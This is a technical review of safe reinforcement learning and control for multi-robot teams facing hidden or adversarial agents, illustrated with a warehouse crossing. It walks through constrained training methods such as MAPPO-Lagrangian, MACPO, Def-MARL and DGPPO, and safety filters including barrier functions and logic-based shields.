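# Safe reinforcement learning and control in multi-agent systems with hidden or adversarial agents

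## Hidden agents, adversarial agents and what safety means

Safe multi-agent control, a branch of robotics and machine learning, studies how groups of robots, drones or vehicles can avoid doing harm while each makes its own decisions. In this field, an agent is any robot, vehicle or program that observes, decides and acts in an environment it shares with others. Many methods assume that agents can see one another and that all follow the agreed rules. Part of the field drops one or both assumptions and considers agents that are out of sight or that work against the team, possibly as members of it.

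A warehouse crossing illustrates most of the difficulties. Three robots carry bins through aisles lined with tall shelves. Robots A and B approach the crossing along different aisles, and the shelves block their view of each other. Robot C waits on the far side, where it can see part of both aisles. The robots exchange short messages several times a second, giving their positions, speeds and any people they have seen. A worker may be standing behind the shelves. One of the robots may also be compromised, meaning an attacker can alter its observations, messages or actions. Robot A has perhaps a second to decide whether to drive on, slow down or stop.

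### Learning to act, alone and in a team

The state of the warehouse is everything that affects what happens next, including the position and speed of each robot and person and what each robot carries. Robot A never has the whole state, only an observation, which is the part that its sensors and incoming messages supply. An action is something the robot can do in the next short interval, such as braking, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A single observation may leave out a worker who stepped behind a shelf two seconds ago, so a good policy usually draws on the history of observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies which use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the history.

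Engineers can write a policy by hand. In reinforcement learning the agent finds one by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number that is high when the task goes well: 1 for a delivered bin, say, with a small deduction for each second of delay. The agent adjusts its policy π to increase the expected sum of rewards

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents the method as a framework for making decisions in sequence when consequences arrive late and information is limited. Braking at a blind corner is such a decision. The delay costs something at once, and the benefit comes later, if at all.

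In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn their policies at the same time in a shared environment. This is much harder than learning alone, partly because each agent sees only part of the state. Suppose two robots can each go or wait, and each observes either "clear" or "blocked" at every step. Over three steps, a robot can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the two robots have 16,384 combinations. Over five steps, there are 31 histories, about 2.1 billion policies for each robot, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations for the pair. Amato uses a count of this kind to explain why the worst-case effort of finding the best team policy grows doubly exponentially. Practical methods search the same space without listing every policy.

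Each robot's best action also depends on what the others do. The crossing has two good arrangements, in which either A goes while B waits or B goes while A waits. If each robot learns only how well its own actions have worked, going and waiting can look equally good to both. Neither can then tell which arrangement the other will follow, and both may go. While A is adapting to B, B is also adapting to A, so A's past experience is with a partner whose behavior has since changed. Amato notes that, for this reason, one of the simplest methods may never settle. In this method, each agent estimates the long-run value of its own actions and treats the others as part of the environment.

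The most common remedy is to train the team together with full information and then let each robot act on its own observations. This helps robots that trained together, but by itself it offers little protection against a worker who never appeared in training or a teammate that has stopped following its trained policy.

### What counts as safe

Robots that never leave their charging stations avoid every collision and deliver nothing. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, accordingly separate safety (something bad never happens) from liveness (something good eventually does). They define safety by means of a safe set, the set of system states that count as safe. For the warehouse a natural choice is

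S = {x : ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≥ 2 metres for every pair of agents i and j},

where x is the state of the whole system and pᵢ is the position of agent i. The system is safe if, whenever it starts in S, it stays in S at all later times. Control theorists call this property forward invariance. Robot A can check by itself that it is clear of a shelf, but its distance from robot B depends on both robots, so this kind of safety belongs to the team as a whole.

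A system can be inside the safe set and still be unable to stay there. A robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from a standing worker and heading straight for them, it still satisfies the two-metre rule, but even if it brakes immediately, it will stop only 1 metre away. Methods with strong guarantees, including the barrier functions used in many safety filters, must therefore act while a safe action still exists.

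Designers who call a system safe may mean different things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At the weakest level, the designer only encourages safe behaviour or limits an average. To limit an average, training assigns a safety cost to each unsafe state or action and must keep the expected total below a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit on expected cost as the standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning. At the second level, the system respects the safety constraint with at least a stated probability. At the strongest level, the system never violates the constraint, as long as its stated assumptions hold.

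These promises can rank the same two teams differently. Suppose that every second in which two agents are less than two metres apart costs 1, and that the limit is an expected cost of 1 per shift. One team gets too close for a single second in every shift. Another keeps its distance in 99 shifts out of 100 and spends 100 seconds too close in the remaining one. Both meet the limit exactly, but only the second team would satisfy a promise of no violation in at least 99% of shifts, and neither would satisfy an absolute promise. The expected cost equals the probability of a collision in the special case where the only cost is a single cost of 1 when a run ends in a collision, and later costs count in full.

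A probability also needs a stated period of time. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, whereas Kushwaha and colleagues describe limits on the probability of ever failing. The difference is large. A robot that makes ten steps a second, and keeps its distance with probability 0.999 at each step, makes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. If the steps were independent, its chance of completing all of them without a violation would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

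Absolute guarantees avoid this arithmetic, but Brunke and colleagues stress that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. Such an assumption might be that nobody walks faster than a given speed, or that the brakes deliver their rated force. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that hard safety requires an accurate model and an available correction when danger arises, and that it makes the system more cautious. It recommends soft limits during training and a hard filter in operation. That seems sensible for a warehouse where the assumptions hold, but hidden and adversarial agents can make them false.

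### What the team does not know

Dangerous agents differ in which piece of information the team lacks or has wrong. The worker behind the shelves means no harm, but the team does not know whether anyone is there. A hidden agent is one that may be present but that the team does not observe, for instance because something blocks the view. Robot A can still work out from its map of the shelves which patches of floor it cannot see, and an assumed top walking speed limits how far anyone could come out of them. At 1.5 metres per second, a person at the edge of the shelf could be 3 metres into the crossing two seconds later. An agent's reachable set is all the positions it could occupy by a given time, under stated limits on its motion.

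When a person steps out or another company's robot comes into view, robot A can measure the newcomer's position and speed and has a rough estimate of what it can physically do, but has no measurement of its goal. An uncooperative agent fails to yield, while an adversarial agent acts or communicates to cause failure or unsafe states. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, a position paper without experiments, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) consider agents that must cooperate with partners they have never trained with. They argue that an adversary may call for different behaviour than a partner who is merely bad at the task, and that an adversary may be secretly controlling one of the partners. At the crossing, for example, giving way helps a clumsy partner, but a hostile one can exploit it to drive robot A into a corner.

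An attacker can also leave a robot's policy intact and falsify its observations, so that the robot acts reasonably for a situation that does not exist. If its readings place the worker half a metre too far away, it brakes too late. The other robots still have true readings, and the team still knows the deceived robot's policy. The team's supervisors, however, cannot rely on the delivery count to alert them. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) altered the observations of some members of trained teams and raised the safety cost while the task reward stayed near its normal level.

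Attackers can also exploit messages, which a team can hardly do without when each member sees only part of the floor. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) models an adversary who alters the messages that a single agent receives. In the warehouse, robot C would report a person and robot A would receive a report of an empty aisle. The sender may also be the source of the false message. A Byzantine agent is a team member that may deviate arbitrarily from the agreed rule while appearing to function, so a Byzantine robot C could send any message. Robot A still has its own sensors and the messages from other robots, but it can compare them only where their views overlap. If only C can see a patch of floor, A cannot check C's report about it.

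Finally, the executed action may be wrong even when every observation and message is true. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that agrees on a joint plan, after which an unknown, fixed subset of members changes its own part just before execution, for example from "B waits" to "B goes". The team sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but not which members are compromised or which actions they actually took, so it cannot separate the effect of sabotage from the ordinary physics of the environment. The model suits tasks in which the effects of several actions blend, such as a few robots pushing one heavy load. It suits a crossing less well, because a camera there would often reveal a robot that drove when it should have waited.

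### Threat models and the limits of a defence

A threat model states what an adversary knows, what it can change and how many agents it controls. Zhu and colleagues specify their attacker's knowledge, capability and objective. It knows the full state and the algorithms in use, can shift the observations of a limited number of agents by a limited amount, and aims to raise the safety cost without noticeably reducing reward. Changing any of these assumptions can change the right defence. Sun and Wang prove, for example, that the team has an optimal deterministic policy if the attacker sees its plan before interfering. If the attacker must choose without seeing the current plan, the team may need to randomise so that the attacker can't predict its actions.

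Each defence relies on some information being correct, and a different attack may corrupt that information. If robot A slows enough at blind corners to stop for anyone who might step out, it protects a hidden worker until a false message leads it to treat the corner as already checked and empty. Robot A could compare messages from several robots before acting on any of them. That helps against a robot C that sends false messages, but not against a robot B whose messages are true but whose wheels do not follow the plan. As Sun and Wang point out, the executed action itself does the damage, and screening messages cannot undo it. Even a safety filter on robot B, which changes a proposed action only as far as safety requires, is useless if the attacker overwrites the action after the filter has passed it.

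Experiments on learned policies support this reasoning. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance, on tasks ranging from robot hands and quadrotors to traffic and power networks. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others. For example, policies that withstood noise in all agents' actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. So a claim that a team is robust means little unless it specifies the disturbance and the agents affected.

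A defence that suits its threat model must also work on a real machine, among people. To operate in real time, it must produce an answer before the situation has changed. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres during a computation that takes a tenth of a second. To keep resource use low, the defence must fit within the processor, memory and battery that a small robot can carry. A system is transparent if people outside the design team can find out which rules, data and assumptions it depends on. A single decision is interpretable if people can understand the reason for it, as when a shift supervisor can understand why robot A stopped at an empty crossing.

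## Training a team of agents under safety constraints

A team of agents can learn to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected safety cost below a limit. Most methods for this assume that every agent will act after training as it learned to.

### The constrained Markov game

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set the problem out as a constrained Markov game. The game has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. It also has one reward for the whole team and, for each agent, a safety cost with a limit. (An agent may have several costs, each with its own limit.) At every step the agents' separate choices form a joint action, such as "A brakes, B drives on, C waits". All three robots then receive the same reward, while robot i incurs its own cost Cᵢ,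 say 1 for each second that it spends within two metres of another agent. The aim is to

maximise J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to Jᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜⁱ)] ≤ dᵢ for every agent i.

Here π is the team's joint policy, sₜ the state at step t, aₜ the joint action, aₜⁱ robot i's part of it, R the team reward, γ the discount factor and dᵢ robot i's limit.

In this formulation, an agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. Other agents affect its later costs by changing the state. In Gu and colleagues' example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment, but the traffic it causes can create hazards soon afterwards. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), by contrast, the whole team shares one cost and one budget per run. This suits a team whose members are jointly responsible for harm, but with a shared budget of 3, one robot can use up the whole amount, which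 separate limits of 1 each would prevent.

Robots usually train with full information but later act on their own observations. Garg and colleagues call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Each robot has an actor, a neural network that turns the robot's observations into actions. Training also uses critics, networks that estimate future reward or future safety cost from the state. The algorithm uses the critics' estimates to calculate an action's advantage, which is how much more reward (or cost) the action brings than the policy's average in the same state. After training, the robots need only their actors.

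### A price on unsafe behaviour

One of the two algorithms that Gu and colleagues propose, MAPPO-Lagrangian, turns each limit into a price. It builds on MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a common method for training teams without constraints. Agent i now maximises

J(π) − λᵢ(Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ),

where λᵢ is the price of one unit of safety cost. In simplified form, the algorithm adjusts the price by

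λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls, though never below zero, while the agent stays under it.

Suppose robot A has a limit of 1 on its expected safety cost, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5 and a step size α of 0.1. If its expected cost is 3, the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.7. Suppose also that rushing through the crossing adds 0.6 to the reward and 1 to the safety cost. The update changes the net benefit of rushing from 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so training now favours slowing down. If A's expected cost then drops to 0.4, the second update lowers the multiplier to 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.64, but slowing down is still better because the net benefit of rushing is 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04.

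Each policy update must also be small, because the advantages are estimated for the old policy. MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore ignores any gain from moving an action's probability outside a band around its old value. If the band extends 20% either side of the old value, an update that raises an action's probability from 10% gains nothing by going above 12%.

### Updating one agent at a time

The other algorithm, MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), treats the limit as a condition that every update must meet. Both algorithms update the agents one after another in random order. If A comes first, it improves its policy while B and C keep their old ones. B then updates its policy to account for A's new one, and C accounts for both. If A and B updated at the same time, each might decide to go because the other used to wait. Updating in sequence works because the advantage of a joint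 action equals the sum of the agents' individual advantages, provided that each agent takes the earlier agents' actions as given.

MACPO keeps each new policy inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy in which the old data are still a fair guide. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Gu and colleagues prove that

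Jᵢ(new) ≤ Jᵢ(old) + Lᵢ + νᵢ Σₖ Dₖ.

Lᵢ is the change in cost estimated from agent i's own cost advantages, and Dₖ is the largest divergence, over all states, between agent k's old and new policies. The factor νᵢ equals 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute value of agent i's cost advantage. If every agent keeps the right-hand side below all the limits, the team stays within the limits after each update. With a matching penalty on the reward side, the expected reward also never falls.

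The theorem requires exact advantages and a starting policy that already meets the limits. It also permits only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, νᵢ is 39,600. If a robot is one unit below its limit and its predicted change in cost is zero, the whole team's total divergence can be at most about 0.000025. Checking the divergence in every state is also impossible in a large problem. MACPO therefore limits the average divergence over sampled states, uses simple approximations of reward and cost, and shrinks each step until the sampled constraints hold. If the result still breaks a limit, a recovery step reduces the cost alone. The guarantee of safety at every update therefore applies only to the idealised procedure, which the neural-network version approximates.

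Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, such as an ant with four agents that each moved two joints. The ant incurred a cost of 1 whenever it came within 1.8 metres of a wall or toppled over. Both algorithms started from unsafe policies and soon brought the cost to about zero, while three methods without constraints largely ignored the limits. Neither safe algorithm earned more reward than HAPPO, one of the unconstrained methods, on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO. The ant's legs are joined in one body and succeed or fail together, so these tests provide little evidence about separate vehicles that meet at a crossing.

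Both algorithms date from 2021, and MAPPO-Lagrangian now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Some of these keep the cost limit but change how the team meets it. In *Co2PO* (2026), agents post a warning on a shared board only when they predict imminent danger, giving their position, their intention and whether they will yield. The trained teams met their cost limit in evaluation, although violations occurred early in training. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains agents inside a learned model of the environment. Agents trained with a fixed penalty weight, which counted cost and reward advantages equally, met a tight cost limit that agents trained with an adjustable weight exceeded. The comparison covered only one task per benchmark, but it suggests that adjusting the weight can be the weak part of the method.

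### What a limit on expected cost permits

Even an exact solution to a constrained Markov game can allow collisions, because the game's limits apply to averages. If a collision counts as 1 and ends the run, a limit of 0.01 per crossing permits, on average, one collision per hundred crossings, or five a day for a team that makes 500 crossings daily.

A team can satisfy a limit on discounted cost even if it collides in every run. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. At ten steps a second, a team that collided 30 seconds into every run would satisfy a limit of 0.05.

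Setting the limit on the expected total safety cost to zero rules out violations, except with probability zero, because safety costs are never negative. But the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily training penalizes safety costs, can then never fall. In the earlier example, a limit of zero would raise the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.8 after a cost of 3, and then to 0.84 after a cost of 0.4, even though the robot had become much safer. As the multiplier grows, each violation changes the policy more, and training becomes unstable.

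### Def-MARL: a budget in place of a price

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, do without the price. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, minimises a task cost J, such as total delay, and measures danger by a violation h, which is positive when an agent is unsafe and negative when it has room to spare. For a whole run, h is the largest violation by any agent at any step, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for one dangerous moment. Def-MARL then looks for the smallest task budget z at which some joint policy achieves

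max{h(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0.

The maximum is zero or less only if the team is both safe and within budget. Mathematicians call this the epigraph form of the problem, after the region on or above a function's graph. Suppose that a team had only three joint policies to choose from:

| Joint policy | Task cost J | Largest violation h | Maximum when z = 5 | Maximum when z = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
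| Take turns | 7 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait for empty aisles | 12 | −1 | 7 | 5 |

With a budget of 5, no policy brings the maximum down to zero. The smallest budget that works is 7, with the agents taking turns. The Lagrangian method multiplies the safety cost by λ, but Def-MARL subtracts z from the task cost, so a large z does not make the training steps larger.

The team trains with many randomly chosen budgets, and each policy receives the remaining budget as an extra input. In operation, each agent searches for the smallest budget at which its own network predicts no violation. In theory, agents in contact must then share these budgets and all adopt the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that omitting this exchange had little effect. On six tasks with three agents, the safety rate (the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run) was 97.9% to 99.0% without the exchange and 96.9% to 99.0%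 with it.

Those six tasks involved reaching goals or holding formations among obstacles. In two more, several agents jointly controlled running robots. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed the tasks about as well as the least cautious ones, with the same settings throughout. MAPPO-Lagrangian depended heavily on the initial weight on its safety penalty. A low weight led to frequent violations, and a high one made the team in a corridor task abandon its goals. Part of the reason is that the official code adjusts the weight with a step size of 10⁻⁷. At that rate, the first update in the warehouse example would have raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.5000002. When Zhang and colleagues increased the step size to 0.003, the method gave its worst results on the three-agent tasks.

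Centralised training limits the size of the team, and the researchers ran out of graphics memory when training more than 16 agents. But a policy they trained with eight agents reached a safety rate of 99.5% with 512 agents at the same density. The rate is the share of agents that stay safe, so an average run still had two or three unsafe agents.

Def-MARL also controlled three small Crazyflie drones that had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals. They succeeded in all 16 trials. The researchers compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones' motion. A central planner succeeded in 87.5% of trials when the researchers assigned each drone a goal, and in none when they didn't. Separate planners with assigned goals succeeded in 62.5%. Each planner assumed that the other drones would hold their current velocity,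 and some drones came too close when that was wrong. With seven drones, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine trials. These results are encouraging, but a system that fails one time in ten would still have about an 18% chance of passing 16 trials without a failure.

### DGPPO: learning a barrier along with the policy

DGPPO, from the same group, also restricts how quickly a team may approach danger. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, train the policy together with a barrier function, whose value b is nonnegative only in safe situations and may shrink only at a limited rate. In the form they use, each step must satisfy

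b(next) ≥ (1 − a) b(now), with a = 0.3.

If b is 2 now, it must be at least 1.4 after one step and 0.98 after two, so it can approach zero but never fall below it. The barrier is called "discrete" because it works in time steps, and "graph" because it represents agents and their neighbours as a network, which lets the same function handle a changing number of neighbours.

Writing such a function by hand is difficult when robots have limited braking and a limited view. Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed, deterministic policy supplies one. The function's value is the smallest safety margin that will occur in the rest of the run if every agent follows that policy. This minimum can't shrink during the run because it already accounts for all the remaining steps. The algorithm can therefore learn a barrier by running the current policy and recording the margins. A poor policy also yields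 a barrier, but it is nonnegative in few states.

In each round of training, DGPPO runs the policy once with random variation to explore and once without it to learn the barrier function. The algorithm then lowers the task cost where the barrier condition holds and reduces the violation where it doesn't. It doesn't need a model of how the robots move or an existing policy to correct.

Averaging can also hide safety failures here. Suppose that the breach value is −3 in half of the states and +1 in the other half, where a positive value means that the condition fails. The average is −1, which looks acceptable. DGPPO replaces negative values with zero before averaging, so the average becomes 0.5 and reflects the failures. Using the plain average produced an unsafe policy on a task in which agents push a package.

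Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven main tasks in three simulators, mostly with three agents, but with five and seven in one task. It had the lowest task cost of all methods with a safety rate near 100%. MAPPO-Lagrangian again favoured either safety or the task, depending on the initial weight of its safety penalty, and its training curves spiked sharply when that weight could change quickly. Replacing DGPPO's learned barrier with a hand-written distance rule lowered the safety rate by roughly 15% on the package task. With 512 agents, after training with eight, the safety rate was 98.5%, or about eight unsafe agents per run. DGPPO needs twice as much simulated experience per update as the other methods, and Zhang and colleagues do not recommend it for much denser crowds than those in training.

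The mathematical guarantees of Def-MARL and DGPPO do not extend to the trained networks. Def-MARL's guarantee assumes an optimal policy and exact predictions. DGPPO's guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, which its developers say is hard to achieve by learning. Garg and colleagues conclude that constrained multi-agent learning in general has guarantees in theory but not in practice. Def-MARL and DGPPO also compute violations from an agent's observations, so a worker behind the shelves does not affect the calculation until that worker comes into view.

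In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely less on learning. A trained policy sets each agent a nearby target every few steps, and a fixed controller steers towards it while correcting unsafe motion. On six simulated tasks, the method was safer and more successful than DGPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with safety rates from 98.6% to 99.9%. Its success rates, which count agents that stayed safe and reached their goals, ranged from 65% to 99%. After training with three agents, it remained safe with up to 21 on a map of the same size, where the other methods often failed. The fixed controller keeps the team safe from the start of training, apart from violations in under 2% of cases. Guo and colleagues attribute these violations to discrete time steps, agents' limited views and the cap on how many neighbours the controller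 considers, none of which their safety theorem covers. The theorem also assumes that every agent runs the controller.

### When a partner stops cooperating

Every method in this section relies on some form of that last assumption. Suppose that robot A goes first in half of its encounters with robot B, and that B, which trained alongside it, yields 99% of the time. If every failure to yield leads to a collision with a cost of 1, A's expected cost per encounter is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01. If an attacker then takes control of B and makes it never yield, A's expected cost rises to 0.5, even though A's policy hasn't changed.

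The limit in a constrained Markov game applies to the joint policy, and the attacker has replaced B's part of it. MACPO's bound adds up the divergence of every agent's policy, so if B completely stops taking an action it used to take, the divergence is infinite and the bound allows any cost. DGPPO's barrier has the same weakness, since it gives the smallest future margin only if every agent follows the learned policy.

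A fixed controller can depend on cooperation too. Guo and colleagues' controller keeps a braking margin between two agents equal to the square of their closing speed divided by twice their combined braking power. Suppose that A and B approach each other at 2 metres per second each, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The margin is 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres, which is just enough if both brake, because each needs 2 metres to stop. If B doesn't brake, A still takes two seconds and 2 metres to stop, but B travels 4 metres in that time. The distance between them therefore shrinks by 6 metres, 2 more than the margin allows, and B is still moving.

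## Filters that correct unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between an agent's policy and its motors and corrects unsafe actions. The policy can be a hand-written rule or a neural network that is still in training. Unlike a limit on expected cost, a filter checks every action, so it can rule out violations if its model of the agents' motion is correct and a safe action exists.

### The barrier condition

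Most filters for robots that move continuously rely on a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the system's state x that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set. For two robots that must stay 2 metres apart, h can be their distance minus 2 metres. The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. It could do so by forbidding any decrease, but then two robots could never move closer together, even from opposite ends of the warehouse. The barrier condition instead ties the permitted rate of decrease to the remaining margin:

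dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, robots with a margin of 10 metres may approach each other at up to 10 metres per second, which hardly restricts them. With a margin of 10 centimetres, they may approach at only 10 centimetres per second. Once the margin is zero, it may not shrink at all.

Forward invariance follows from the product rule. Multiplying h by the growing factor e^(αt) gives

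d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0,

so e^(αt) h never decreases, and therefore h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0). If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

DGPPO's barrier, which had to keep at least 70% of its value at each step, applies the same idea in discrete time. *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems* (Berducci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves the discrete-time version by multiplying the fractions kept at each step. If each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − γ of the margin, where γ is a barrier coefficient between 0 and 1 (not the discount factor), then at least (1 − γ)ᵗ of the margin remains after t steps. The proof still works if γ changes from one state to the next.

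### The nearest permitted action

The filter can influence dh/dt only through the action u. Many robots move according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes without any action and g describes the effect of the action. By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u). In any given state this is linear in u, so the barrier condition cuts the space of actions along a flat boundary and permits one side. The filter then solves

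minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x) and u ∈ U,

where u_prop is the action that the policy proposes and U is the set of actions the robot can physically carry out. With a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly, although the time still matters on a small onboard computer.

Suppose that robots A and B approach each other head-on and set their speeds directly. They are 3 metres apart, each wants to drive at 1 metre per second, and α is 1 per second. The margin h is 3 − 2 = 1 metre, and it shrinks at the closing speed, so dh/dt = −(v_A + v_B). The barrier condition becomes

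v_A + v_B ≤ 1 metre per second.

The proposed speeds add up to 2 metres per second, so the filter must intervene. It minimises (v_A − 1)² + (v_B − 1)², which gives each robot a speed of 0.5 metres per second and a total squared change of 0.5. Letting A drive at full speed while B stops would also satisfy the condition, but with a total squared change of 1. If both robots keep following the filter, they are 2.37 metres apart after one second and 2.05 metres after three, and the distance never falls to 2 metres.

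This result depends on B carrying out its part of the joint solution. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025), both robots solve the same joint program and each carries out its own part of the answer. If B ignores the answer and continues at 1 metre per second while A takes half the permitted closing speed, the margin shrinks at 1 + h/2 metres per second and reaches zero after 0.81 seconds, even though A has followed its filter exactly. To satisfy the condition alone, A would have to stop at once and then reverse at up to 1 metre per second, which a shelf behind it could prevent. A filter can instead plan for the worst action the other robot could take, but this requires more space.

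### Limited brakes and backup policies

Most vehicles control their acceleration and cannot change speed instantly. The first derivative of the distance then depends on speeds but not on the action, so the quadratic program cannot enforce the barrier condition by changing the action. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., 2025) uses the standard remedy, a high-order barrier function, which applies the condition twice. It defines ζ = dh/dt + αh and requires dζ/dt ≥ −αζ.

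For a robot driving at speed v towards a standing worker, with α = 1, this condition requires a braking rate of at least 2v − h. At 2 metres per second and 5 metres from the worker, h is 3 and the robot must brake at 1 metre per second squared, the maximum for the robot in the earlier examples. If the worker appears at 4.5 metres, the filter requires 1.5 and the program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the robot 2.5 metres from the worker, half a metre short of the two-metre limit. The function h is a valid barrier only if every state that counts as safe has an available action that satisfies the condition, so it is not valid for a robot with these brakes.

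A backup policy, such as braking, avoids the problem. The designer subtracts the braking distance from the margin:

h = distance − 2 − v²/(2b),

where b is the maximum braking rate. At 2 metres per second and 4.5 metres from the worker, the new margin is 0.5 metres, and the barrier condition asks for braking of at least 0.75 metres per second squared. Full braking keeps this margin constant, so a permitted action always exists.

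Backup CBFs extend the idea to manoeuvres that have no simple formula. The designer chooses a backup policy and a small set of states that are safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a clear spot. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and, as in DGPPO, uses the smallest margin along the path as its barrier. This minimum also includes the margin by which the path ends inside the known safe set, so the backup action always satisfies the barrier condition. The filter can be more cautious than necessary. For example, if the backup policy only brakes, the filter rejects states from which the robot could have escaped by swerving.

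Model predictive shielding uses the same simulation to choose between the learned action and the backup action, without computing an intermediate one. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) adapts it to teams. A state counts as recoverable if all agents can brake to a standstill from it without a collision. At each step, a central computer simulates the learned actions and checks whether the next state is recoverable. If so, the team carries them out. Otherwise, the agents that could no longer stop safely switch to braking, and the computer checks again.

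The check is repeated because one robot's braking can endanger another. If robot A brakes for an obstacle, robot C may run into it from behind, so C has to brake too, while B can carry on in another aisle. If the checks stop producing changes without finding a safe combination, every robot brakes. This option is always available because the previous step allowed only a recoverable state. The safety proof extends this argument to every step by induction.

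In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of MAMPS, three or four robots drove among three or four obstacles. The safety check covered up to the next 120 steps, or three seconds, which is the time a robot needed to stop from top speed. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policy alone kept robots safe less than half the time, even though its training had penalised collisions. With MAMPS, every robot stayed safe in all 500 episodes. Robots also reached their goals far more often (in many cases about ten times as often) than with a simpler shield that made the whole team brake whenever one robot needed to. Teams of three reached their goals nearly as often with MAMPS as without a shield, but teams of four reached theirs much less often. The safety guarantee assumes a deterministic and correct model of the motion, and a central computer that has the state of every robot and obstacle.

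### Shields built from logical rules

Barrier functions suit actions that vary smoothly. When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as stay, left and right, engineers can build the filter from rules in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". They can use it to require that two robots never occupy the same cell, or that no robot enters the crossing until the previous one has left.

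*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) turns a safety rule into a filter before training starts. A program first translates the rule into an automaton, a finite set of states and the transitions between them, with some states marked as violations. The designer supplies a second automaton that roughly describes how the agents' actions change their situation. The program combines the two into a game in which the environment determines what happens and the agents respond with a joint action. It then finds the winning region, the states from which the agents can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. This region excludes states that do not yet break the rule but from which the agents cannot be sure of avoiding a violation.

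During training, the shield allows any joint action that leads to a state in the winning region. It replaces any other joint action with one that leads there, changing as few agents' actions as possible. In one example, a blue and an orange agent stand in neighbouring cells of a corridor. Blue proposes to stay, and orange proposes to move into blue's cell. The shield makes orange stay and penalises it so that its policy learns to avoid such moves.

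Penalties alone were less effective than shields. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for collisions without using a shield, a simple learning method still produced collisions, and on two of four maps its agents stopped pursuing their targets. A better method still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in evaluation, depending on the map. With a shield, it had none, and on three maps its agents reached their targets in fewer steps.

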